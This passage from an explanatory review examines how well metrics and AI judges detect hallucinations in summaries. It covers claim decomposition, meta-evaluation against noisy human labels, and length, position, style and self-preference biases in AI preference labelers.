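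The new check makes mistakes too. An article about the rock group Twisted Sister said the band would perform two shows, and a summary repeated this correctly. The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the faithful summary scored 0 on that question. Answering from the article was also the weakest step in QAGS. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions and found that 32.5 percent were potentially answerable from the article but got a wrong answer, while 8.75 percent made no sense.

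### Asking a language model for a verdict

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, replace these chains of small models with two prompts to a large one. The first prompt contains the source and the summary. For each summary sentence, the model writes a short reason and chooses a category: one of the seven FRANK error types, "other error" or "no error". The second contains a list of key facts, which people or a model have drawn up. The model decides which of them the summary conveys and in which sentences. Three scores follow:

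$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{|S_{\text{fact}}|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{|\{k : (k,s)\in E\}|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{Conciseness} = \frac{|\{s : (k,s)\in E\}|}{|S|}$$

$S$ is the set of summary sentences, and $S_{\text{fact}}$ contains those marked "no error". $K$ is the list of key facts, and $E$ contains every match between a key fact $k$ and a sentence $s$ that conveys it. The bars mean "the number of".

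The landlord post has about four key facts: the sale, the end of the lease, the visits this weekend and the tenant's question. The table shows scores for the plain and smooth summaries given at the start, and for a short one, "My landlord is selling the house and my lease runs until August."

| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3/3 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
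| Smooth | 1/2 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Short | 1/1 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% |

The smooth summary loses points only for faithfulness. Its conciseness stays at 100 percent because the sentence with the invented repairs also conveys key facts. A strict checker could also fault its second sentence, because the word "so" links the lease to the tenant's question in a way the post does not.

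### Whole sentences or single claims?

The smooth summary's first sentence contains two true facts and one invention, so the whole sentence counts as unfaithful. Many checkers therefore divide sentences into atomic claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible fact that preserves the original meaning and is verifiable without the surrounding text.

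The smooth summary makes six such claims: the landlord is selling, he cannot afford the repairs, the repair costs are why he is selling, he wants to bring buyers this weekend, the lease runs until August, and the tenant wonders whether to let them in. The post supports four of the six, so the summary now scores 67 percent instead of 50. Studies that report the share of supported content are comparable only if they use the same unit.

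Splitting can also erase an error. If a splitter reduces "My landlord is selling the house because my lease ends in August" to its two facts, both pass and the false causal link goes unchecked. Leaving sentences whole can miss errors too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models often accepted a statement with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

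The measured benefit of splitting is small and uneven. In tests by the *MiniCheck* team, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and changed smaller checkers' scores by −3.3 to +1.2 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies also found no consistent gain across text lengths and checkers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps when each small claim comes with its own matching evidence and the verdicts on those claims are reliable. Otherwise, it can make no difference or do harm.

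Checking a sentence claim by claim can cause faithful sentences to be rejected, because a sentence passes only if all its claims pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 19 percent of faithful sentences that contain four claims.

### Negation, scattered evidence and cost

A question-answering metric can miss an added "not", because its questions center on noun phrases. If a summary wrongly says "My landlord is not selling the house", the metric might generate the question "What is my landlord not selling?", and a model reading the post may still answer "the house". Trained checkers can make the reverse mistake and penalize a harmless negation. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) reworded faithful sentences without changing their meaning. For example, they changed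 "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to "did not realize" that it was not on that day. Such changes often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and from UniEval, a model that rates text by answering yes-or-no questions about it. They had less effect on the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers prompted to rate consistency.

When the evidence is spread over several sentences, the result depends on how much text the checker processes at once. SummaC's usual version checks against one source sentence at a time. A question-answering metric that copies its answers from the source would probably return "1,500" for the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium, because the figure 3,000 doesn't appear there. AlignScore and MiniCheck can combine sentences within a passage, and a large language model can use the whole document if it fits in the prompt.

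However, a large model's own knowledge can also affect its ratings. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini documents altered to contradict well-known facts. It rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the documents were accurate. This is still rare, but the same weakness could lead a labeler to overlook the addition of Juncker's title.

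Most of the smaller metrics can only check a summary against excerpts of a long document. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, built excerpts from the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and their neighbors, then kept the best score from these excerpts. They tested six metrics on science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. Longer excerpts generally helped, but no metric was reliable throughout. The metrics did worst on sentences that resembled many parts of the source, such as one that condenses a whole plot, because no single excerpt contains all the evidence. A newer version of MiniCheck could process far more text at once, up to 32,000 tokens (words or word pieces). Most harmless edits barely changed its scores, but it too had trouble with negation, especially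 in the human rights judgments.

Cost separates the methods most clearly. *MiniCheck* gives these figures for checking about 13,000 claims at 2024 prices:

| Checker | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (largest original model) | Entailment | $0.24 |
| SummaC | Entailment | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | $1.87 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted model | $107 |
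| GPT-4 with sentences split into claims | Prompted model | $212 |

Checking all the sentences of a summary in one prompt can make large models cheaper to use. On one set of dialogue summaries, this cut GPT-4's cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with similar accuracy. Speed also matters when a metric provides rewards during training. Laban and colleagues found that SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, while two question-answering metrics processed between 20 and 40 on the same hardware.

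### Why a metric and a labeler can disagree

A faithfulness metric estimates how much of a summary the source supports. An AI labeler usually decides which of two summaries is better overall, so it can reasonably choose the less faithful one. In the landlord example, the short summary scores 100 percent on faithfulness and the smooth one scores 50 percent. If a labeler weights faithfulness and completeness equally, both summaries average 75 percent, and a little credit for flow makes the smooth one win.

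The metric may also give two summaries the same score. The plain and short summaries both score 100 percent for faithfulness, but a labeler that has to choose between them will probably pick the plain one because it includes the tenant's question.

Seeing two summaries together can also change the judgment. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that language models favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two texts than when they rated each one alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a similar effect and adds that forcing a choice produces a ranking even when two texts hardly differ. However, rating summaries one at a time does not necessarily measure faithfulness. In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues' labeler rated each summary alone, but for its overall quality.

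The metric can also be wrong. Because SummaC averages sentence scores, it can score a summary with one fabricated sentence (0.65) above a faithful summary in unusual words (0.60). A labeler that chose the faithful summary would then appear to prefer hallucination. A study needs human annotations to establish whether the metric or the labeler was wrong before it counts such disagreements against the labeler.

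## How often do metrics and AI judges catch the hallucinations that people find?

Researchers measure the mistakes of metrics and AI judges by comparing their verdicts with human annotations, a process called meta-evaluation. In one broad test on summaries, the best language model that judged without annotated examples averaged 77 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50. The human labels contain errors too, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes are correct verdicts.

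### How a meta-evaluation works

People label a set of summaries as faithful or hallucinated. The metric or judge then scores the same summaries without seeing the labels, and researchers count how often the results match the labels. If a metric outputs a number, researchers also have to choose a threshold below which a summary counts as hallucinated.

Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common. If 82 of 100 summaries are faithful, a metric that labels every summary faithful is right 82 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, because it catches none of the hallucinated ones.

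Early evaluations of metrics often compared rankings of whole systems. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of summaries by 16 systems and tested whether metrics ranked the systems in the same order as the experts. A metric can pass that test and still misjudge many individual summaries, because its errors average out over each system's output. An AI labeler chooses between two individual summaries, so an error on either one can change its choice.

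Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on individual texts in *TRUE*. They converted the labels in 11 existing datasets, five of them about summarization, to a yes-or-no label for whether the source supports the whole text. To avoid depending on a threshold, they reported the probability that a metric scores a random faithful text above a random hallucinated one. Over nine of the datasets, the best entailment metric averaged 81.5 percent and the best question-answering metric 80.7 percent. Averaging the scores of three metrics raised the result to 86 percent, which suggests that the methods make different mistakes.

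### How reliable are the human labels?

In the SummEval data, five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for factual consistency and three other qualities. The two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

One article was about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. A summary of it contained the false statement that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts rated its consistency 2.0, and the crowd workers rated it 3.4. Another summary repeated the word "camera" three times but was factually accurate. The experts rated its consistency 5.0, but the crowd workers gave it only 3.2, lower than their score for the summary with the false statement.

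The experts also agreed poorly at first, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers. Their agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and rechecked large differences. Bao and colleagues also had FaithBench's annotators, whose first-round agreement was sometimes as low as 0, discuss their disagreements. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also draw annotators toward a shared opinion that another group would not reach.

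### Newer summaries are harder to check

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. The researchers themselves settled the 100 cases in which two of the datasets had given the same summary opposite labels.

They also grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the metrics' balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for the newest systems than for the oldest. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, dropped from 80.3 to 61.6 percent. Most of the annotated summaries came from the old systems, which made obvious errors such as repeating themselves, so results for the whole collection overstated the metrics' accuracy on newer summaries.

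The pattern was less clear for one-sentence BBC summaries, where QAFactEval improved from 60.5 to 65.9 percent. Even the "new" systems in this study, such as BART and T5, predate ChatGPT.

### Trained checkers and prompted judges

Tamber and colleagues compared small models trained to detect hallucinations with general language models that received only a prompt. They used four datasets: AggreFact's newest group, summaries from RAGTruth by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, meeting summaries from TofuEval, and FaithBench. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, of selected checkers that judged each summary as a whole. HHEM is a detector from the company Vectara. One prompt comes from FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard, and the other asks the model to reason before it answers.

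| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large (trained) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters (trained) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FACTS prompt | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
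| o3-mini, reasoning prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of the checkers compared, at 77.4 percent. MiniCheck, a much smaller model, came within four points of it. The prompt mattered about as much as the model. Switching o3-mini to the reasoning prompt raised its score by 6.4 points on TofuEval but lowered it by 5.5 on FaithBench. A developer who writes one labeling prompt and never tests it against human labels could lose that much accuracy without noticing.

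Small models improve a lot with training on this task. In *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, which scored 57.4 percent on single sentences with only a prompt. Training on fewer than 6,000 human-labeled summaries raised this to 69.8 percent, and training on about 103,000 summaries labeled by a larger Llama model raised it to 73.4 percent. The advantage of the AI labels came from their quantity, since training on an eighth of them, still more than twice the number of human labels, gave a score of 68.6 percent, slightly below the result with human labels.

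### Why scores on FaithBench are so low

Bao and colleagues chose the articles in FaithBench using disagreements among five automatic detectors. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two of them are wrong, so they cannot average more than 60 percent on it. This selection lowers the scores of those five in particular, including HHEM and GPT-4o. It also favors difficult cases, which lowers other judges' scores. The best result without annotated examples was o3-mini's 68.8 percent. Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to challenging summaries, so this figure is a poor estimate of how o3-mini would do on ordinary ones.

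Both studies have several authors who work for Vectara, which develops HHEM and has customers who want fewer hallucinations. The company benefits if people see hallucination as a serious problem that existing tools don't solve. But the studies report weak results for Vectara's own detector, and the human annotations are public.

Tamber and colleagues also propose FaithJudge, a method that improves the results considerably. FaithJudge gives the judging model nine other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. With these examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries (81 percent) and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones (87 percent), for a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent. It still passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst problem was a benign addition.

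FaithJudge caught more hallucinations when it was given more annotated examples, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. The examples probably help partly because several models often make the same error on an article, so an annotation of one summary can reveal the error in another. FaithJudge works well for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles. It would be far less practical for labeling preference pairs, because people would first have to annotate several summaries of every document.

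### When the label is wrong

Some of the apparent metric errors in these tests are annotators' mistakes. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 texts that their three best metrics had all misclassified and found that the human label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 texts, 10 labels were wrong.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues examined such disagreements with newer judges. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries in SummEval and in QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries. Two people then reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases in which the two models and the label did not all agree, and the first 100 such cases from SummEval.

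| Who contradicted the label | Reviewers sided with the model or models, QAGS-C | Reviewers sided with the model or models, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 6 of 8 (75%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| GPT-5 mini only | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

When Gemini disagreed with all the others, it had usually flagged a hallucination, while GPT-5 mini had usually passed a summary that the others flagged. The reviewers tended to agree with whichever side had flagged a hallucination, which explains the difference between the two models.

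These percentages probably overstate how often the models were right. The reviewers saw each model's explanation and the passage it flagged, but no similar support for the original labels. Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and when they could not agree, a majority vote that included both models decided the case. They also did not recheck cases where both models agreed with the label, so errors common to all three remain in the data.

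*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter procedure, in which two of its authors reviewed disagreements without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. In a sample of 160 BBC summaries from the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, a group of four older models contradicted the label 63 times, and the label was wrong in 27 of those cases (43 percent). The models and summaries differ from those in the 2026 study, so blind review may not be the only reason for the lower figure. Even so, 27 wrong labels in 160 is an error rate of about 17 percent, enough to distort a comparison of judges that differ by only a few points.

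Annotators may also overlook a single false sentence in an otherwise good summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models check summaries one sentence at a time, then looked for summaries that people had passed but that contained a sentence all five models flagged. A reviewer reread 78 such sentences from four datasets and confirmed that the source did not support 61 of them. On two of the datasets, human labels consistently matched the average quality of a summary's sentences better than they matched the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The evidence on the other two was mixed.

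Annotators could easily be this lenient with the smooth landlord summary, because most of it is true. If an annotator passes it and an AI judge flags the invented repairs, the meta-evaluation counts the judge's correct detection as a false alarm.

Correcting the labels usually raises strong judges' scores. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, Gemini's plain accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 86.0 to 90.2 percent. The true gains are probably smaller because of how the review worked, but the scores reported for capable judges on these older datasets are still likely too low.

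### Newer judges and longer documents

*LongNovel* (2026) tests more recent models on much longer texts. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels. The passages are about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for judges that received only a prompt.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
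|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model did no worse on long passages than on short ones. The results at the two longest lengths are quite uncertain because there were only 100 summaries at each. At 100,000 tokens, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-chat runs from 65 to 82 percent. The trained checker MiniCheck scored 50 percent at the shortest length and lower at all the others.

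LongNovel used language models to insert some of the errors in this test into human-written summaries. For other summaries, models produced the initial labels, which people then revised. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make by accident. The judges also raised false alarms, sometimes flagging a summary because it used different words from the novel or left out a minor detail.

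Even a capable judge can fail to distinguish good summaries from slightly worse ones when it rates them. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), an AI judge gave five summarization systems average faithfulness scores between 4.96 and 4.99. People gave GPT-5 an average of 4.42 and another system 3.98. If a developer used such AI ratings as rewards, as in direct RLAIF, the training signal would barely reflect these differences in faithfulness.

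None of these judges is among the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well do better. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but on answers to short factual questions. Its human labels record whether each answer is factually true, so the results do not show how well these models check a summary against its source.

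### Most flagged summaries can be faithful

Hallucinations are common in many benchmarks but may be much rarer in a developer's own data, and this changes what a flag means. Take 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are hallucinated. A judge that catches 70 percent of hallucinated summaries and passes 80 percent of faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent, close to the best averages in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. It flags 70 of the 100 hallucinated summaries and 180 of the 900 faithful ones. The chance that a flagged summary is hallucinated is therefore

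$$\frac{70}{70+180} = 0.28$$

Seventy-two percent of the judge's flags are false alarms. If half of the 1,000 summaries were hallucinated, the same judge would flag 350 hallucinated summaries and 100 faithful ones, so 22 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

The judge is still useful as a filter. Only 30 of the 750 summaries it passes contain hallucinations, so discarding everything it flags cuts the hallucination rate from 10 to 4 percent. This also discards 180 faithful summaries, which matters little if a model can easily write more.

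### From detecting to choosing

Preference labels depend on how the judge compares the two summaries in a pair. Suppose a developer forms 1,000 pairs from summaries, 10 percent of which contain hallucinations, and that both hallucinations and the judge's mistakes occur independently in the two summaries of each pair. About 810 pairs will have two faithful summaries, 180 will have one faithful and one hallucinated summary, and 10 will have two hallucinated summaries.

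In the 180 mixed pairs, the judge flags only the hallucinated summary in about 101 and only the faithful one in about 11. In the other 68, it flags both or neither. A labeler that always prefers an unflagged summary to a flagged one needs another way to choose in those 68 pairs. If it chooses at random, it picks the faithful summary in 135 of the 180 pairs, or 75 percent, which equals the judge's balanced accuracy. If it chooses the smoother summary, it picks the faithful one in 56 percent of the 180 pairs when the hallucinated summary is always smoother, and in 94 percent when the faithful one always is.

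The judge will also flag exactly one summary in about 259 of the 810 pairs where both are faithful. These false alarms affect more than twice as many pairs as its correct detections. If the false alarms are random, they mostly add noise. But if the judge tends to flag unusual wording, as some judges did with the novels, training will favor summaries that copy the source.

All these figures assume that the labeler puts faithfulness first, which it may not do if it also weighs coverage and flow. A labeler that is bad at detecting hallucinations may still often choose faithful summaries if it prefers short texts and the hallucinated summaries tend to be longer. How well a labeler detects hallucinations limits how reliably it can act on faithfulness itself, but to predict its choices, we also need to know what else it rewards and how the two summaries differ in those qualities.

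## Do length, position and familiar style sway AI labelers?

AI labelers often choose the longer of two summaries, and many of their choices change when the same summaries appear in the opposite order. Showing labelers each pair in both orders cancels most position errors, but the preference for length stays in the labels. That preference is not always a mistake, because a longer summary may cover more of the source.

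### When is a preference for length a bias?

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the problem, defines verbosity bias, or length bias, as a preference for longer answers even when the quality is the same. In the first experiment, a small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. This does not prove bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

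The researchers therefore compared GPT-4's choices with human ones, using a public collection of paired chatbot conversations. People also tended to prefer the longer conversation, but GPT-4 often chose it even when people had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measure the bias as a difference between two error rates:

$$\text{length bias} = P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

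A labeler's length bias is how often it disagrees with people when they chose the shorter text, minus how often it disagrees when they chose the longer one. A labeler with disagreement rates of 45 and 12 percent would score 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A labeler that copied people's choices exactly would score zero, even if people had chosen long texts for their length alone.

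Length bias may differ for summaries. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries better scores for faithfulness and coverage, though mainly when it graded them one at a time.

### Longer summaries won three comparisons in four

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 science articles that *The Guardian* published between July and October 2025. GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B each summarized every article. Four judges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and again GPT-OSS-120b, then chose the summary they preferred from each pair. Each judge saw all six pairs per article in both orders, making 2,400 choices for each prompt layout.

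The longer summary won about 74 percent of the decided comparisons between first drafts. The prompt had set a word limit, but the drafts still varied widely in length. The researchers then controlled length with a procedure called Divide-Verify-Refine:

1. The target is 10 percent of the article's length, and a summary may miss it by up to 10 percent either way.
2. A program counts the words in the draft.
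3. If the draft falls outside the range, the model receives the word count and the target, and rewrites it.
4. After five attempts, the process restarts in a new conversation with a lower stated limit. It stops after 100 attempts and keeps the closest draft.

Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached that final cap. Once the lengths were close, the longer summary won about 57 percent of decided comparisons (55 to 59 percent, depending on the judge). On average, the winner was about one word longer than the loser, down from 13 or 14 words.

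Rewriting the summaries to a target length also changed what they said, so the drop from 74 to 57 percent does not measure the effect of length alone. GLM-4.5-Air, which appears in half of the model pairs, typically wrote first drafts at 23 percent of the target length. Its drafts probably left out many facts that the other summaries included. The feedback on a short draft also suggests adding "more important details", so the rewriting made the summaries more alike in coverage as well as length.

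Zarei and colleagues collected no human preferences or faithfulness labels. Longer summaries may have won because they were long, because they covered more of the article, or because they added claims the article does not support.

### How could a study separate length from coverage?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how length and information each affected GPT-4's judgments of answers to general instructions. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 therefore seemed to reward information more than word count.

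This is only partly reassuring, because Hu and colleagues measure information by how hard the text is to predict, and an invented detail can be as hard to predict as a true one. By this measure, the landlord's repairs could count as extra information.

A study of summaries could vary length and coverage separately. These three versions of the landlord summary are all faithful:

| Version | Summary | Words | Key facts |
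|---|---|---|---|
| Short | My landlord is selling the house and my lease runs until August. | 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Padded | My landlord has told me that he is selling the house, and the lease I have on it runs until August. | 21 | 2 of 4 |
| Full | Landlord is selling the house and wants viewings this weekend. Lease runs until August. Do I have to let buyers in? | 21 | 4 of 4 |

The short and padded versions contain the same key facts, so a consistent preference for the padded one would suggest length bias. The padded and full versions have the same number of words, so a preference for the full one would suggest the labeler rewards coverage. Style could still influence these preferences, because padding can make a text clumsy and the full version is clipped. People would therefore need to rate each version's fluency and check its coverage and faithfulness.

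With many such pairs, researchers could estimate the separate effects:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,\Delta L + b\,\Delta C + c\,\Delta F$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the labeler chooses one summary over the other, averaged over both presentation orders. $\Delta L$, $\Delta C$ and $\Delta F$ are the differences in length, coverage and fluency, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights to estimate. A positive $a$ would mean that the labeler rewards length even when coverage and fluency are equal. Human choices on the same pairs would show whether people also reward length.

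### Reversing the order

Zarei and colleagues also used their length-controlled summaries to study the effect of position. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed their preference on 24 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

The favored position depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek chose the first summary shown on 52 percent of pairs even after the two were swapped, and chose the second both times on 1 percent. When the article came last, it chose the second both times on 26 percent of pairs and the first both times on 7 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

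The researchers suggest that judges rely on position when little else distinguishes two summaries. Some reversals are random. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11 to 15 percent of their choices.

Two changes to the judging procedure reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders. The judge could answer "equal", and before comparing the summaries, it wrote an analysis of each one's consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compared the summaries on each criterion, with both analyses in the prompt.

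The table gives percentages of criterion-level comparisons. Disagreement means the judge chose a different summary in each order, or chose a winner in one order and "equal" in the other.

| Judge | Article's place | Disagreement with neither change | Disagreement with both changes | Same winner in both orders, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
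| GPT-5-mini | First | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent, but neither was reliable alone. When judges compared overall quality without reflection, adding the "equal" option increased disagreement in six of the eight settings.

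The size of the improvement depends partly on the starting point, because forcing a choice on every criterion often produced more disagreement than asking for one overall choice. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with itself on 28 percent of overall choices, compared with 36 percent after both changes. In the other seven settings, making both changes produced less disagreement than forcing one overall choice.

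Much of the new agreement consists of ties. With both changes, the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent. A developer who trained only on those winners would need many more pairs. On consistency with the article, the criterion closest to faithfulness, the judges answered "equal" in both orders on 40 to 82 percent of pairs. Without human labels, we cannot know whether these summaries were equally faithful or the judges missed the differences.

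Order effects also occur when AI labelers score responses against a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a seemingly cosmetic change of order in the prompt changed the top-ranked response of GPT-OSS-120b, the least biased judge in the study, in 21 to 38 percent of cases.

### Familiar wording

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, studied whether GPT-4 prefers predictable text. They measured the perplexity of summaries in SummEval. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict the wording. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it rated 2 averaged 8.2. For summaries that human experts gave the same scores, the averages were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.8. This difference between GPT-4 and the experts was smaller for ratings of consistency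 with the source.

GPT-4 also had trouble scoring separate qualities independently. When it scored coherence and then consistency in the same answer, the two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for people. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which an earlier score influences a later one. A summary that flows well could therefore get a high faithfulness score partly because the judge has just rated its flow highly. Asking about faithfulness in a separate prompt would avoid this.

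Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared model-written summaries with human ones in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They collected 6,744 model summaries of news and how-to articles, and more than 94,000 judgments from nine fairly small models. To limit length bias, they used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words. They scored each model summary by how many words and short phrases it shared with the human summary.

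The judges rarely chose the human summary. They preferred even summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for model summaries was stronger when the two texts shared less wording. As the overlap grew, the judges more often chose the same position after the order was swapped.

The position effect makes sense, because many of the high-overlap summaries were rephrased versions of the human ones and differed little from them. The preference for model summaries is harder to interpret. It could reflect a shared machine style, but summaries with different wording may also contain different facts, and Fang and colleagues had no human ratings of which summary was better. Length may also have had some effect, since Zarei and colleagues found that models often miss the length they are asked for.

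### Do models favor their own summaries?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to compare their own news summaries with those of people and other models. They used 1,000 BBC articles and 1,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail. They showed each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence to get a score. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model favors its own summaries.

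| Judge | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Preferences that reversed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.505 | 89% |

Only GPT-4 strongly favored its own summaries on both sets. To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 500 BBC articles to identify its own summaries. Its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898. However, they did not control for quality, so a model may have chosen its own summary because it was better. All three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. The human summaries of the BBC articles are the articles' introductory sentences, in which Maynez and colleagues often found unsupported facts, so a model that rejects them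 may sometimes be choosing the more faithful summary.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the test with a control for quality. They selected cases in which GPT-5, acting as a neutral judge, had ranked the model's summary below a rival's. They then replaced the model's summary with another model's summary that had also lost to the rival's. A judge that favors itself should vote for its own losing summary more often than for the replacement.

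GPT-4 favored the replacements over its own losing summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it gave its own summaries an average probability of 49 percent, about 18 points less than it gave the replacements. The gap was about 23 points on the BBC articles, and GPT-3.5 gave similar results. The replacements came from newer models and may have been better summaries even though they also lost, so the test does not prove that GPT-4 disfavors its own work. It does remove the evidence of self-preference in these summaries. On some other tasks, Roytburg and colleagues still found self-preference after applying the control.

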